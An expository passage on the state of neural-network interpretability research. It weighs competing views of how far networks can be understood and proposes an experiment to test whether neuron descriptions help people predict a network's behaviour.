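The measurements fit the degree view better than the others, though imperfectly. When researchers returned to GPT-2 XL and to the design of InceptionV1, they understood much more than before. Progress seemed to stall in 2024 and 2025, as the limit view predicts, but it resumed when researchers changed the unit they studied, so the limit on sparse autoencoders did not apply to every method. The unlearning results count against the idea that tests of behaviour are enough, whereas the success of simple probes shows that people can do some important tasks with very little understanding of the network.

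A defender of the limit view can fairly answer that the most impressive figures concern single neurons. Knowing the parts of a system is different from knowing why it behaves as it does, and explanations of behavior so far cover less: a quarter of the prompts in one study, and a few small tasks in networks built to be readable. Barez and colleagues still list incompleteness as an open problem, along with whether the methods will scale to larger models, hold for new kinds of input and withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them. They also point to a growing gap between what models can do and how well people understand how they do it. If models grow faster than methods improve, the newest models could become more opaque even as every older one becomes less so.

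It would help to test whether descriptions of a network's neurons let people predict its behavior. Researchers could give one group the descriptions and a record of the network's past answers, and another group only the past answers. Both groups would then predict what the network will do with unusual inputs they haven't seen. If the first group did no better, the descriptions would have added little understanding of the whole network, even if each one was accurate.
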